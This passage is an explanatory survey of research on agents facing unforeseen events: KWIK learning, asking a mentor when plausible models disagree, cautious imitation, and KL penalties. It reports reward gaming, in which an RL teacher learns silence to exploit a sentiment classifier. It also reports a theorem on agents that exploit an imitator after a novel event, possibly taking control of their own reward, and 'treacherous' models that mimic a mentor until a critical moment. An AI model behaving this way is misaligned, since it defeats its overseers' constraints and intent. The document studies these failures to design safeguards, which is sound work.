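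Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people follow the rule. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched twenty draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They then estimated the share of each prize, under a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers. The experimenters had told 151 participants that the urn held exactly two prizes, and had warned the other 193 that they might add new ones. They then emptied a second urn into the first, adding 15 balls with a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others, and asked for new estimates.

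On average, participants lowered their estimates for the original prizes by 8 to 14 percentage points. The average ratio between those estimates changed by less than 0.04 in every group, and this change was statistically significant only for participants who had been warned and then saw the high prize. However, only 68 of 343 participants kept exactly the same ratio. Most of the others raised or lowered it slightly, so the rule describes the average participant better than it describes individuals.

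The participants were much worse at reserving probability for prizes they hadn't seen. Of the 193 who knew that new prizes might appear, only six reserved any in their first estimates, and 27 did after the surprise.

In the second experiment, 174 participants drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each colour, including colours they had not yet seen. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between their estimates for the old colours again showed no significant change, although many participants left those estimates unchanged. Because the experimenters asked about unseen colours directly, more people allowed for them, and about a third still expected another colour after the last draw.

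In both experiments, the urn still held its old contents after the surprise. In a later version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found that people eventually replaced their whole model when a complete change of regime was possible. That seems right, because the old ratios are worth keeping only if whatever produced them is still operating. An agent therefore has to judge whether the surprise adds something to its old world or replaces it, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't help it make that judgment.

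### Correcting the forecasts directly

An agent can also leave its models alone and learn to correct its forecasts. Ryan Carey's post *Online Learning 1* describes a bias-detecting online learner, devised by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, that does this. The learner has a set of "experts", which are rules for adjusting whatever forecast it is about to make. It gives each expert a weight and looks for a forecast that the weighted average of their adjustments would leave unchanged. Once it sees the outcome, it works out how well each adjustment would have done and shifts weight towards the experts that would have done better.

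Suppose the robot has to forecast the probability p that the next parcel breaks. One expert moves any forecast a tenth of the way towards 1, and the other moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. If the first has weight w, their combined adjustment is

0.1 · w · (1 − p) − 0.1 · (1 − w) · p

which is zero when p = w. With equal weights, the robot forecasts 0.5. Each broken parcel shows that a higher forecast would have been better, so w rises and the forecast rises with it. If the chute is blocked, the forecast approaches 1, although the robot has no model of a blocked chute.

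The method has a guarantee that doesn't assume realizability. With a standard learning algorithm and a suitably smooth measure of error, always following any one expert's adjustments would have reduced the learner's total loss by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average reduction per round approaches zero. If the adjustments are continuous and the forecasts lie in a bounded range, such as 0 to 1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that there is always a forecast the experts would not change. Finding it can take far too much computation when the adjustments are complicated, but it is easy when they are linear, as Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 with a very similar method.

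The learner removes only the errors that its experts can correct. If parcels alternately break and arrive intact, neither of the robot's two experts helps, and the robot would need an expert whose adjustment depends on whether the previous parcel broke. The learner also needs outcomes to learn from, and the robot with the dogmatic prior never gets any from the chute.

### Where the alternatives come from

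All these methods either choose among alternatives that someone has supplied or leave room for one that someone still has to think of. Ortoleva requires each possible event to have a positive probability under at least one of the agent's priors, but the priors could all still be false. The robot's three original models already meet this requirement, since they give every sequence of broken and intact parcels some probability.

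Adding another level, with weights over whole collections of priors, does not solve this for an agent that averages. A weight of 0.9 on prior A and 0.1 on prior B is equivalent to a single prior, and averaging such mixtures again also gives a single prior. A model that appears in none of the collections still has zero weight, however many levels the agent has. A universal prior would include every computable model, but no agent can compute it.

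Suppose the chute jams only when two parcels go down within a minute of each other, and none of the robot's priors or corrections accounts for the time between parcels. The robot can switch priors or adjust its forecasts, but it still cannot tell which parcels will break. A warehouse worker who has noticed the timing could supply the missing hypothesis, and the robot could test it against its old records if they include the times.

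## What does disagreement among an agent's models or modules show?

A worker who knows why the chute jams can help the warehouse robot only if the robot asks. Disagreement among the robot's models is one sign that it should ask. The robot can calculate this disagreement before it risks a parcel, whereas the ratio test works only after a run of bad forecasts. What the disagreement shows depends on where the conflicting forecasts come from.

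### Rival hypotheses, copies and modules

When hypotheses in one posterior disagree, the data so far have not settled which of them is right, but more data could. After one breakage, the robot's three models put the chance of another at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Weighted by the models' probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, these forecasts average 0.54. If we count a broken parcel as 1 and an intact one as 0, the variance of the next outcome is 0.54 × 0.46, or 0.248. Differences between the models' forecasts account for 0.078 of this. The other 0.170 is chance variation that the models predict, and on average it would remain even if the robot found out which model was right.

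Engineers often train several neural networks of the same design on the same data, with different random starting settings, and these networks can also disagree. If they label a new picture differently, the data did not determine the label, since changing the starting settings was enough to change it. But the networks have no posterior weights, and nobody chose them to cover the possible explanations, so they may all have learned the same one.

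Disagreement between modules with different jobs can reveal an error. Suppose the robot's camera module reports that a parcel has reached the bottom of the chute, while its weighing module reports an empty scale. Either one of the modules is wrong, or the parcel landed beside the scale and the robot's assumption about how the reports fit together is wrong. The disagreement shows that there is an error, but not where it is. By contrast, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 from two hypotheses need not indicate a fault, because an agent that is still learning should have rival hypotheses like these.

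### Two measures

The simplest measure of disagreement is the spread, the largest forecast of some quantity minus the smallest. For the robot's three forecasts of breakage it is 0.8. Total variation distance compares two whole forecasts, p and q, over all the possible outcomes x:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. It is 0 if the forecasts are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

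| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scratched | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Crushed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both models give the same chance of an intact parcel, so a robot that measured only the spread in that chance would find no disagreement. The total variation distance between their predictions is 0.3, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.6). If a scratch costs $10 and a crushed parcel $100, the models' expected costs are $14 and $41, a spread of $27.

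Total variation can also be large when the difference is trivial. If one model is certain that a parcel weighs 10 kilograms and another is certain that it weighs 10.1, the distance is 1, the maximum, while the spread is only 0.1 kilograms. A designer has to choose a measure that reflects the differences that matter to the decision.

Neither measure uses the models' weights, so a model with a weight of one in a billion can trigger the alarm unless the agent first restricts the comparison to models in its plausible set.

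### A game with "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a kind of learning, KWIK for short, that uses disagreement to decide when to answer. It works like a game:

1. The environment picks a true model from a set H that the learner knows.
2. In each round, the environment asks a question. The learner either answers or says "I don't know".
3. If an answer is off by more than a set error ε, the learner loses the whole game.
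4. If the learner says "I don't know", it sees the outcome and plays on.

The learner must keep its chance of ever losing below a set limit, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The game assumes realizability, but unlike "probably approximately correct" learning, it allows the questions to be chosen in any way, including in response to what the learner has done.

Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly makes the same journey and can choose among three routes. Each stretch of road has known amounts of three features, and the agent has to learn the cost per unit of each feature. The true unit costs are 1, 2 and 0, so the top route costs 12, the middle one 13 and the bottom one 14. The agent takes the middle route first and learns that a stretch with one unit of every feature costs 3 and that a stretch with only the first feature costs 1. Unit costs of 1,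 1 and 1 fit these data. An agent that adopts them expects the other two routes to cost 14 each, so it keeps taking the middle route forever.

A KWIK learner considers every set of feature costs that fits its observations. The sets all agree that the second and third features together cost 2, so the learner knows the cost of the bottom route. They disagree about the cost of the third feature alone, which affects the cost of the top route, so the learner knows that it doesn't know what the top route costs. If it tries that route, it finds the cheapest one on its second trip.

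When H is finite and outcomes have no noise, the learner keeps every model in H that fits all the outcomes it has seen. If the remaining models agree, it outputs their answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", sees the outcome, and discards the models that were wrong.

This learner never answers wrongly, because it always keeps the true model and answers only when all the models it has kept agree. Each time it says "I don't know", at least two of those models have given different answers, so it discards at least one. Since it never discards the true model, it can discard at most |H| − 1 models, and so it says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

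In another of the paper's examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner abstains at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups might come in. He will usually abstain far fewer times. If five regulars come in on the first night, 25 pairs predict a fight and 65 predict none, so the outcome rules out at least 25 pairs.

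### What a KWIK learner can learn

If outcomes are noisy, a single outcome can't refute a model. The learner then keeps the models that have forecast well so far, and abstains when their forecasts differ too much. This takes more data. To estimate one unknown probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, a learner that starts with no particular models needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations. For an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is 185 observations.

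Some infinite classes are also learnable. A linear rule with d inputs, like the road prices, can be learned with at most d abstentions when there is no noise and roughly d³/ε⁴ when there is. To learn the location of an unknown point in the plane from questions about its distance to other points, three abstentions are enough. Li and colleagues also show that when the truth lies in one of k classes and there is no noise, a learner can combine the classes by running a separate KWIK learner for each. It abstains at most as many times as all of those learners combined, plus k − 1 times to settle disagreements between them.

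Other classes can be learned with few mistakes but may require a KWIK learner to abstain many times. Suppose exactly one 20-digit binary code opens a door, and the learner has to predict whether each code will work. A learner that always predicts "no" makes at most one mistake, but a KWIK learner can't predict "no" for a code it hasn't seen tried, so it may have to abstain 1,048,575 times.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, found that allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce how often a learner abstains. Suppose there are 10,000 models and each predicts yes or no. The learner goes with the majority if fewer than 100 models dissent, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 100 models, so the learner can abstain at most 100 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves only the dissenters, fewer than 100 models, and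 from then on the learner can abstain whenever the remaining models disagree. It abstains fewer than 200 times in all, instead of up to 9,999, and a slightly better rule reduces this to about 141. This still requires realizability, and it doesn't help if the learner can't recover from the one mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner either keeps asking a mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

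### Inductive ambiguity

In their 2016 research agenda for MIRI, Taylor and colleagues considered KWIK learning as a way to solve inductive ambiguity identification, the problem of making a system notice when its training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person only then. Their main example is the army's tank classifier. It was unclear from the training pictures whether the labels referred to the type of tank or to the brightness. The story may be a legend, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory. His colleagues had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

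A system can ask its user many questions without discovering that it has learned the wrong concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a classifier that was meant to detect tanks in pictures but learned to detect brightness instead. To find the exact boundary, it might show its user random pixels at medium levels of brightness. The user would label them all "no tank", which would make the brightness threshold more precise without teaching the classifier what a tank is. The classifier needs to look for another concept that fits the training pictures. One suggestion on the page is to block the concept it has already learned, retrain it, and see whether it finds a different one.

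A commenter there doubted that this is a learning problem. The commenter argued that a fairly capable system could predict what a person would say about an unusual picture, so the difficulty is giving it goals that lead it to ask. The reply was that the system may be using the same kind of learning to work out what a user is and what the user wants, so a designer can't assume it has already learned these things.

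Taylor and colleagues want a system that makes no significant mistakes after some initial period, which rules out most existing methods. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time, which is not enough if a single error is disastrous. It also assumes that new pictures resemble the old ones, but the Soviets might disguise their tanks after learning about the classifier. KWIK learning meets the standard without that assumption, but efficient methods exist only for simple classes of models, and the true model must be in the class. A version that partly relaxes that last requirement can need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even for linear rules.

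### A wrong prior as a mixture

Jessica Taylor, who gave MIRI's talk on machine learning and AI risk, suggested a weaker assumption, the grain-of-truth condition Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k. Here Q is the agent's prior over labelling rules and P is the right one. The aim is for the agent to do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start. If we subtract P/k from Q, nothing that remains is negative, so for k above 1 we can scale the remainder up into a prior of its own, R. This gives

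Q = (1/k) · P + (1 − 1/k) · R

The wrong prior, Q, is therefore a mixture of the right prior, P, with weight 1/k, and another distribution, R, with the remaining weight. Suppose P gives a blocked chute a probability of 0.2, Q gives it 0.05, and k is 4. R must give it zero, because a quarter of 0.2 is already 0.05. P and R therefore differ by 0.2, even though Q looks like a single confident forecast. The agent's problem is now like ordinary doubt, because one part of its beliefs is right and it doesn't know which.

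The agent can't read P off from Q, because Q can be split in many ways. If it knows only Q and k, it can narrow the right probability of a blocked chute to between 0 and 0.2. For an event to which Q gives 0.5, the right probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can treat a wide range as a disagreement and ask for help. As outcomes arrive, Bayes' rule moves weight to P whenever P forecasts better than Q as a whole.

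The talk reported only initial results, which suggested that an agent could do well and avoid catastrophes in some cases, such as labelling a stream of examples. Later posts on Taylor's ideas proved results for a narrower problem. In *Online Learning 2*, a learner must choose a policy that almost never causes a disaster, but can first practise where disasters do no harm. If one situation in a million leads to disaster, a learner practising on ordinary situations would need about a million attempts, on average, to find one. The learner instead draws situations from its own guess about where disasters happen. If that guess satisfies the grain-of-truth condition with a constant of 100, at least one draw in a hundred will be a dangerous situation.

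*Online Learning 3* drops the separate practice phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks. At each step the learner either tests an action harmlessly or uses it for real. Over T steps, both the number of tests and the shortfall in reward grow roughly as T^(5/6), however severe the possible disaster. Halving the share of steps spent on tests therefore takes 64 times as many steps. The learner also needs overestimates of how often to check each action, and their total can't be too high. Finally, it needs at least one action that is always safe, which a car on a motorway may not have.

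Both posts apply the grain-of-truth condition to guesses about danger rather than to a whole prior over models. They don't establish the general result Taylor was looking for, and *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that its own requirements seem very hard to meet.

### Plans with conflicting parts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a safeguard for agents that build each thought from many small learned models, as he believes the human brain does. The thought of putting on a sock, for example, combines models of hand movements, how socks stretch and having warmer feet.

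Byrnes distinguishes confusion from conflict. An agent is confused when two models with good records make opposite predictions about the same situation. It is conflicted when the parts of a plan fit together but predict very different rewards. In the trolley problem, for example, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. The thought of saving lives predicts a high reward, and the thought of directly causing a death predicts a very negative one. Byrnes expects that engineers could detect both confusion and conflict by monitoring the agent's algorithm.

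He is unsure what to do about confusion, which may be as harmless as a misunderstanding about proteins. He suggests pausing the agent only when the confusion involves something critical to safety, such as its concept of a correction from its supervisor. For conflict, he proposes valuing a plan by its worst part. Suppose a robot's plan predicts a reward of 8 for an early delivery, 1 for a shorter drive and −3 for leaving a crate in front of a fire exit. A robot that averages these rewards would value the plan at 2 and go ahead, but one that takes the minimum would value it at −3 and do nothing, which is worth 0. Alternatively, engineers could pause the agent, suppress each side of the conflict in turn to see what the agent would think, and train it towards the thought they prefer.

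A commenter objected that almost any action has some remote chance of a bad result, so a strict veto might stop the agent from acting at all. Byrnes acknowledged that the threshold is hard to set, since an agent with too sensitive a detector can't do anything and one with too insensitive a detector misses real conflicts. Another commenter pointed out that doing nothing is sometimes clearly worse than the alternatives, and suggested that the agent should keep its options open, gather information and talk to others. Byrnes agreed that freezing would eventually be a bad strategy, but did not want to rely on the judgement of an agent that nobody yet has reason to trust.

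The veto also depends on the agent starting out with suitable values, because a harmful plan goes through if none of its parts predicts a bad reward. Byrnes also suspects that when people think about a plan with good and bad parts, their feelings about the parts move closer together. If an agent learned in the same way, it might stop detecting a conflict in a plan it had considered often enough, even without new evidence. Byrnes thinks the safeguard would probably still work, but he has no proof or experiment to show this, and he calls the proposal vague and incomplete.

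### When agreement misleads

Two models may agree almost everywhere and differ only in the few situations that matter. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers a predictor that gives equal weight to the intended model and to a hostile one, which disagrees with it in a few strategically chosen situations. One answer from a person in such a situation would eliminate the hostile model. But if the system answers 100,000 questions a day and a person can check only one, a question picked at random will probably not be one of these. A system with an explicit list of models could compare their forecasts on every question and send the person the one they disagree on most, but a single neural network doesn't provide such a list.

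The main weakness of disagreement as a warning is that it doesn't appear when all the models share an error. Suppose the bar has a regular who starts fights but no peacemaker. If all ten regulars come in on the first night, each of the owner's 90 pairs predicts no fight, because every pair includes a peacemaker who would be present. The owner confidently predicts a quiet night, but a fight breaks out. Li and colleagues note that the limit on abstentions holds even when the truth is outside H, but that the answers may then be wrong. In this game, the learner sees outcomes only when it abstains, so it may never find out that it was wrong. It discovers that H omits the truth only if the outcomes it sees rule out every model.

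Agreement is strong evidence only if the models make their mistakes independently. If five classifiers are each wrong about 10 per cent of pictures, and they err independently, all five will be wrong about only one picture in 100,000. If they have all learned the same mistake from the same training data, they will all be wrong about the same one in ten. Copies of one network are especially likely to share mistakes, though only experiments can show how often they do. A camera and a scale are less likely to fail together because they measure different things, but if neither can detect a cracked vase inside a sealed box, both will indicate a successful delivery.

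## How can an agent act only where its plausible models agree?

Agreement among an agent's models is weak evidence if they may all share a mistake. It is much stronger evidence if one of them is sure to be right, because any forecast they all make is then also the true model's forecast. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) used this fact in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to design an agent that imitates a mentor. The agent acts by itself only as far as its plausible models of the mentor agree, and otherwise lets the mentor choose.

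Each model assigns a probability to every action the mentor might take next, given the history so far. The agent doesn't have to model the rest of the world, so it avoids the problem of representing that whole world within itself. Earlier theory about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, but Cohen and colleagues' agent gets no restarts. A single mistake can take it into situations where it has never seen the mentor act, and there it is likely to make more mistakes.

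### Choosing the plausible set

A KWIK learner with noiseless data can discard a model after one wrong answer. This agent can't, because the mentor may act partly at random. It uses posterior weights instead. It ranks its models from the heaviest to the lightest, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of the models ranked down to and including it. In symbols, it keeps the nth model if

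wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose the agent has to go left or right, has three models of the mentor, and uses an α of 0.2.

| Model | Weight | Running total | α × total | Kept? | Chance of left | Chance of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The nth model can't have more than 1/n of the total weight of the first n, so the agent never keeps more than 1/α models, which is five here. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses the same rule to decide which models' forecasts of harm to consult.

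### Acting on the lowest probability

The agent's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any kept model assigns to it. It therefore goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.7, it asks the mentor to pick the action. With two kept models, the chance of asking equals the total variation distance between their forecasts.

The agent asks because its models disagree about the mentor. An unpredictable mentor is not enough reason to ask, so if A and B had both given left and right a probability of 0.5, the agent would have picked a direction at random without asking.

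As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the mentor would. The mentor can also take that action when asked, so if the agent asks with probability θ, the action's overall probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the mentor always chose. If B is the true model, for example, the mentor would go left with probability 0.2. With the agent in charge, the probability is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34, which is 1.7 times as high.

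### Keeping the true model

This protection disappears if the true model drops out of the set. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that this ever happens is at most α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. The bound is useful only if α is smaller than w. It also assumes realizability, as do all the paper's guarantees that the agent will resemble the mentor.

The limit follows from Ville's theorem. By Bayes' rule, the true model's posterior weight is its prior weight w divided by the ratio Q/P from the betting test, where Q is the agent's mixture and P is the true model. The chance that this ratio ever reaches w/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the true model's weight is above α, so the model stays in the set.

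In the example, α is 0.2 and B's weight is 0.3, so the theorem guarantees only a one in three chance of keeping B. Suppose B is true, the agent asks, and the mentor goes left, which has a probability of 0.2. A's weight rises to 0.83 and B's falls to 0.09, which is too low to stay in the set. Only A is left, so the agent stops asking. Since it learns about the mentor only when the mentor acts, it gets no more evidence that could bring B back. From then on, it will go left nine times in ten in this situation, whereas the mentor would have done so twice in ten. An α of 0.003 would have kept the chance of losing B to at most 1 per cent.

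### How often the agent asks

An agent that always asked would resemble the mentor perfectly and be useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore also limit the asking. If θₜ is the chance of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The right-hand side is finite, so the chance of asking must approach zero, but the agent may still ask infinitely often. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and never stop asking.

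The cube comes from how the agent gets its data. For a forecaster that sees every outcome, Cohen and colleagues can limit the total squared disagreement among the top models. The imitator sees the mentor act only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ.

They also prove that the agent's choices converge to the mentor's, provided the true model stays in the set. Their last theorem, on rare events, assumes that the world and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If the mentor would be very unlikely to cause some event, the agent is unlikely to cause it too, and as the mentor's probability approaches zero, so does the agent's. If the mentor would never do something, the agent won't either, as long as the true model is in the set. This matters most for disasters with no known upper limit on their harm, which earlier work excluded by assuming that losses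 were bounded.

The bounds in these theorems are far too weak to use. With two actions, a true model with a prior weight of 1 per cent, and an α of 0.0001, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁵. That would allow an agent that acts a thousand times a second to ask the mentor at every step for 150,000 years. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem on rare events gives no guarantee about an event unless the mentor's own probability of causing it is below 10 to the power of −7.3 million.

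The multiplier of 1 + θ gives a tighter bound once the agent has nearly stopped asking. If its chance of asking stays at or below 0.1 per cent for 1,000 steps, no event in that period can become more than 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. The general theorem is much weaker because it must also cover unlucky histories in which the agent keeps asking for much longer than expected.

### The travel agency

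Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the mentor answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star and whether it should look good on Instagram. For each client and question, the mentor says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the mentor, including the true one.

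A client leaves once the recommendations look wrong, meaning that some other set of probabilities explains them more than 100 times better than the client's true preferences do. A client who always wants a Michelin-starred restaurant leaves after a single recommendation without a star.

Over 20 runs with an α of 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked the mentor an average of 487 times per 32,768-step run, and no client ever left. Clients make requests at an average of three in every eight steps, so the mentor handled about 4 per cent of requests. If all the models began with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the true model was at most five in a billion per run. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, but the actual sum almost certainly did not exceed 487, so the method can do far better than the theorem guarantees.

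The agent was extremely cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client. The best-supported model assigned it 0.22, but the agent used 0.11 because of a model with a posterior weight of about one in five million.

The experiment shows that the rule can work when the true model is on a short list and the models differ in ways that ordinary requests soon reveal. It doesn't test what happens when the list omits the true model.

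### Keeping a reward-seeker close to an imitator

An imitator is of limited use to someone who wants an agent to do better than its mentor. A common compromise is to train an agent to earn reward but penalise it for straying from a trusted "base policy". The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy β:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))

The penalty is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If an agent is certain to take an action that the base policy gives a probability of one in 22,000, the penalty is about 10 nats. If the base policy gives the action zero probability, the penalty is infinite.

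This protection can fail when the base policy is itself a learned imitation. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case in which a mentor never presses a certain button, but an imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.5 per cent. The imitation is excellent by the measure used to train imitators, KL(mentor ‖ imitator), which is only 0.005. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the mentor, because the agent sometimes does what the mentor never would.

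The main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit this. The imitator in the theorem uses a universal prior, so the failure doesn't come from leaving out the true mentor. Suppose a warehouse has never had a power cut. For every model of the mentor, the prior also contains a variant that behaves identically until the first power cut and then seeks reward as effectively as possible. If the variant's program is 30 bits longer, it has about a billionth of the original's weight. The two make the same forecasts until the power cut, so even a million days of watching the mentor would leave that ratio unchanged.

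After the power cut, the agent can start acting as the variant predicts. The imitator forecasts each action from the whole history, including the agent's latest actions, so it soon shifts its weight to the variant and no longer gives the new behaviour a low probability. The agent's total penalty is about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent could only get it by taking control of its own reward.

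More training data helps very little. It rules out variants that depend on events that have already happened, but the agent can wait for a new event with a short description. The length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would be worse, because a 1 per cent limit would let the agent assign 1 per cent probability to an action the mentor would never take, even if the base policy were the mentor's own.

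### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it according to how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral, an open-weight model trained only to predict text, generated the student's lines and served as the base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (the word fragments that such models generate), and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

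The agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could establish the silence only some of the time.

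A penalty of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote the training text than from that of the model imitating them. But their doubt rests on a guess about the training text, which may contain many broken transcripts.

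In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average penalty per token was lower. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent.

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an agent can easily switch an imitator into a simple pattern its mentors would not follow. It doesn't show that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also relies on. The outcome in the experiment, a silent teacher, was also not catastrophic.

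### A pessimistic base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the base policy. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any model in the plausible set, so if the true model is in the set, that probability is never higher than the mentor's. A smaller β(a) makes π(a)/β(a) larger, which increases the penalty, so any agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor. The penalty is infinite for any action the mentor would never take, which an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't ensure.

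In the left-or-right example, suppose B is true and the agent always goes left. Its divergence from the mentor is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. An ordinary mixture of A and B gives left a probability of 0.67, so the penalty computed from it would be only 0.41 nats. The cautious imitator gives left a probability of 0.2, so the penalty is the full 1.61 nats.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes can't act. The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.3 here, so an agent that had to choose for itself would use up at least ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, of its budget whatever it chose. A budget of 10 nats would cover at most eight such choices. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent decline to choose and, ideally, ask a person.

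Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the data. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass it.

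In 2024 they wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty of this kind. That changed as developers began training models to reason at length. *DAPO* (2025), a published training recipe, omits the penalty because such models have to move far from where they started. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other recipes that omit it and two that keep it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the base policy with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original. Developers who have removed the penalty can't benefit from a better base policy.

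### Guessing α

To choose α, a designer has to estimate the prior weight of the true mentor model, which is unknown. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance. If α is too high, the agent may exclude the true model and stop asking, as in the left-or-right example. If α is too low, the agent asks more often than it needs to. If the true model's prior weight is ten times smaller and the designer reduces α to match, the limit on asking becomes 10,000 times larger.

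Letting the mentor choose every action for a while at the start can help. If half of the weight is on models that are confidently wrong about each action, the true model's weight doubles each time. But if each false model is wrong about only one step, the true model gains very little from each observation.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that needs neither α nor a prior. It combines several generative models, and the user assumes that at least s of them are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average across all the models. Otherwise it tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance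 for the s safest models.

With models A and B, an s of 1 and a single attempt, the method chooses left with probability 0.2, chooses right with probability 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.7, the same as the imitator. With five attempts, the chance of abstaining falls to 17 per cent, but the limit on risk is five times higher. The method needs enough of the models to be safe, though none has to be true. It also has to abstain when safe models rarely produce the same outputs, and Kalai and colleagues note that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little.

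### Models that agree until a critical moment

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the imitation paper's first author presented the imitator to other AI safety researchers. Christiano, who had raised the possibility of malign hypotheses in the universal prior, replied with a difficult case. Suppose there are 1,000 models of the mentor and 1,000 decisions, and on each decision one model disagrees with all the others. The dissenting model is false on all but one decision, when it is the true model and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. The agent can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask the mentor every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas the error of an ordinary Bayesian forecaster grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

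Cohen agreed that the method can do no better than this in the worst case, but thought that case was unrealistic. Most false models would be wrong about ordinary behaviour, so the mentor's first answers would eliminate them. The number of questions after that would depend on how much prior weight the treacherous models have compared with the true one.

Christiano and Cohen disagreed about that ratio. Christiano would not be surprised if the true model took 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 10³⁰ and the method unworkable. Cohen guessed that the true model is simpler, because a treacherous model has to predict the mentor correctly and also decide when to stop doing so. Christiano answered that a program that works out the mentor's behavior may be shorter than one that contains a full description of the mentor. They didn't settle the question,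 though *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) later argued against several reasons for thinking that advanced imitators could cause human extinction.

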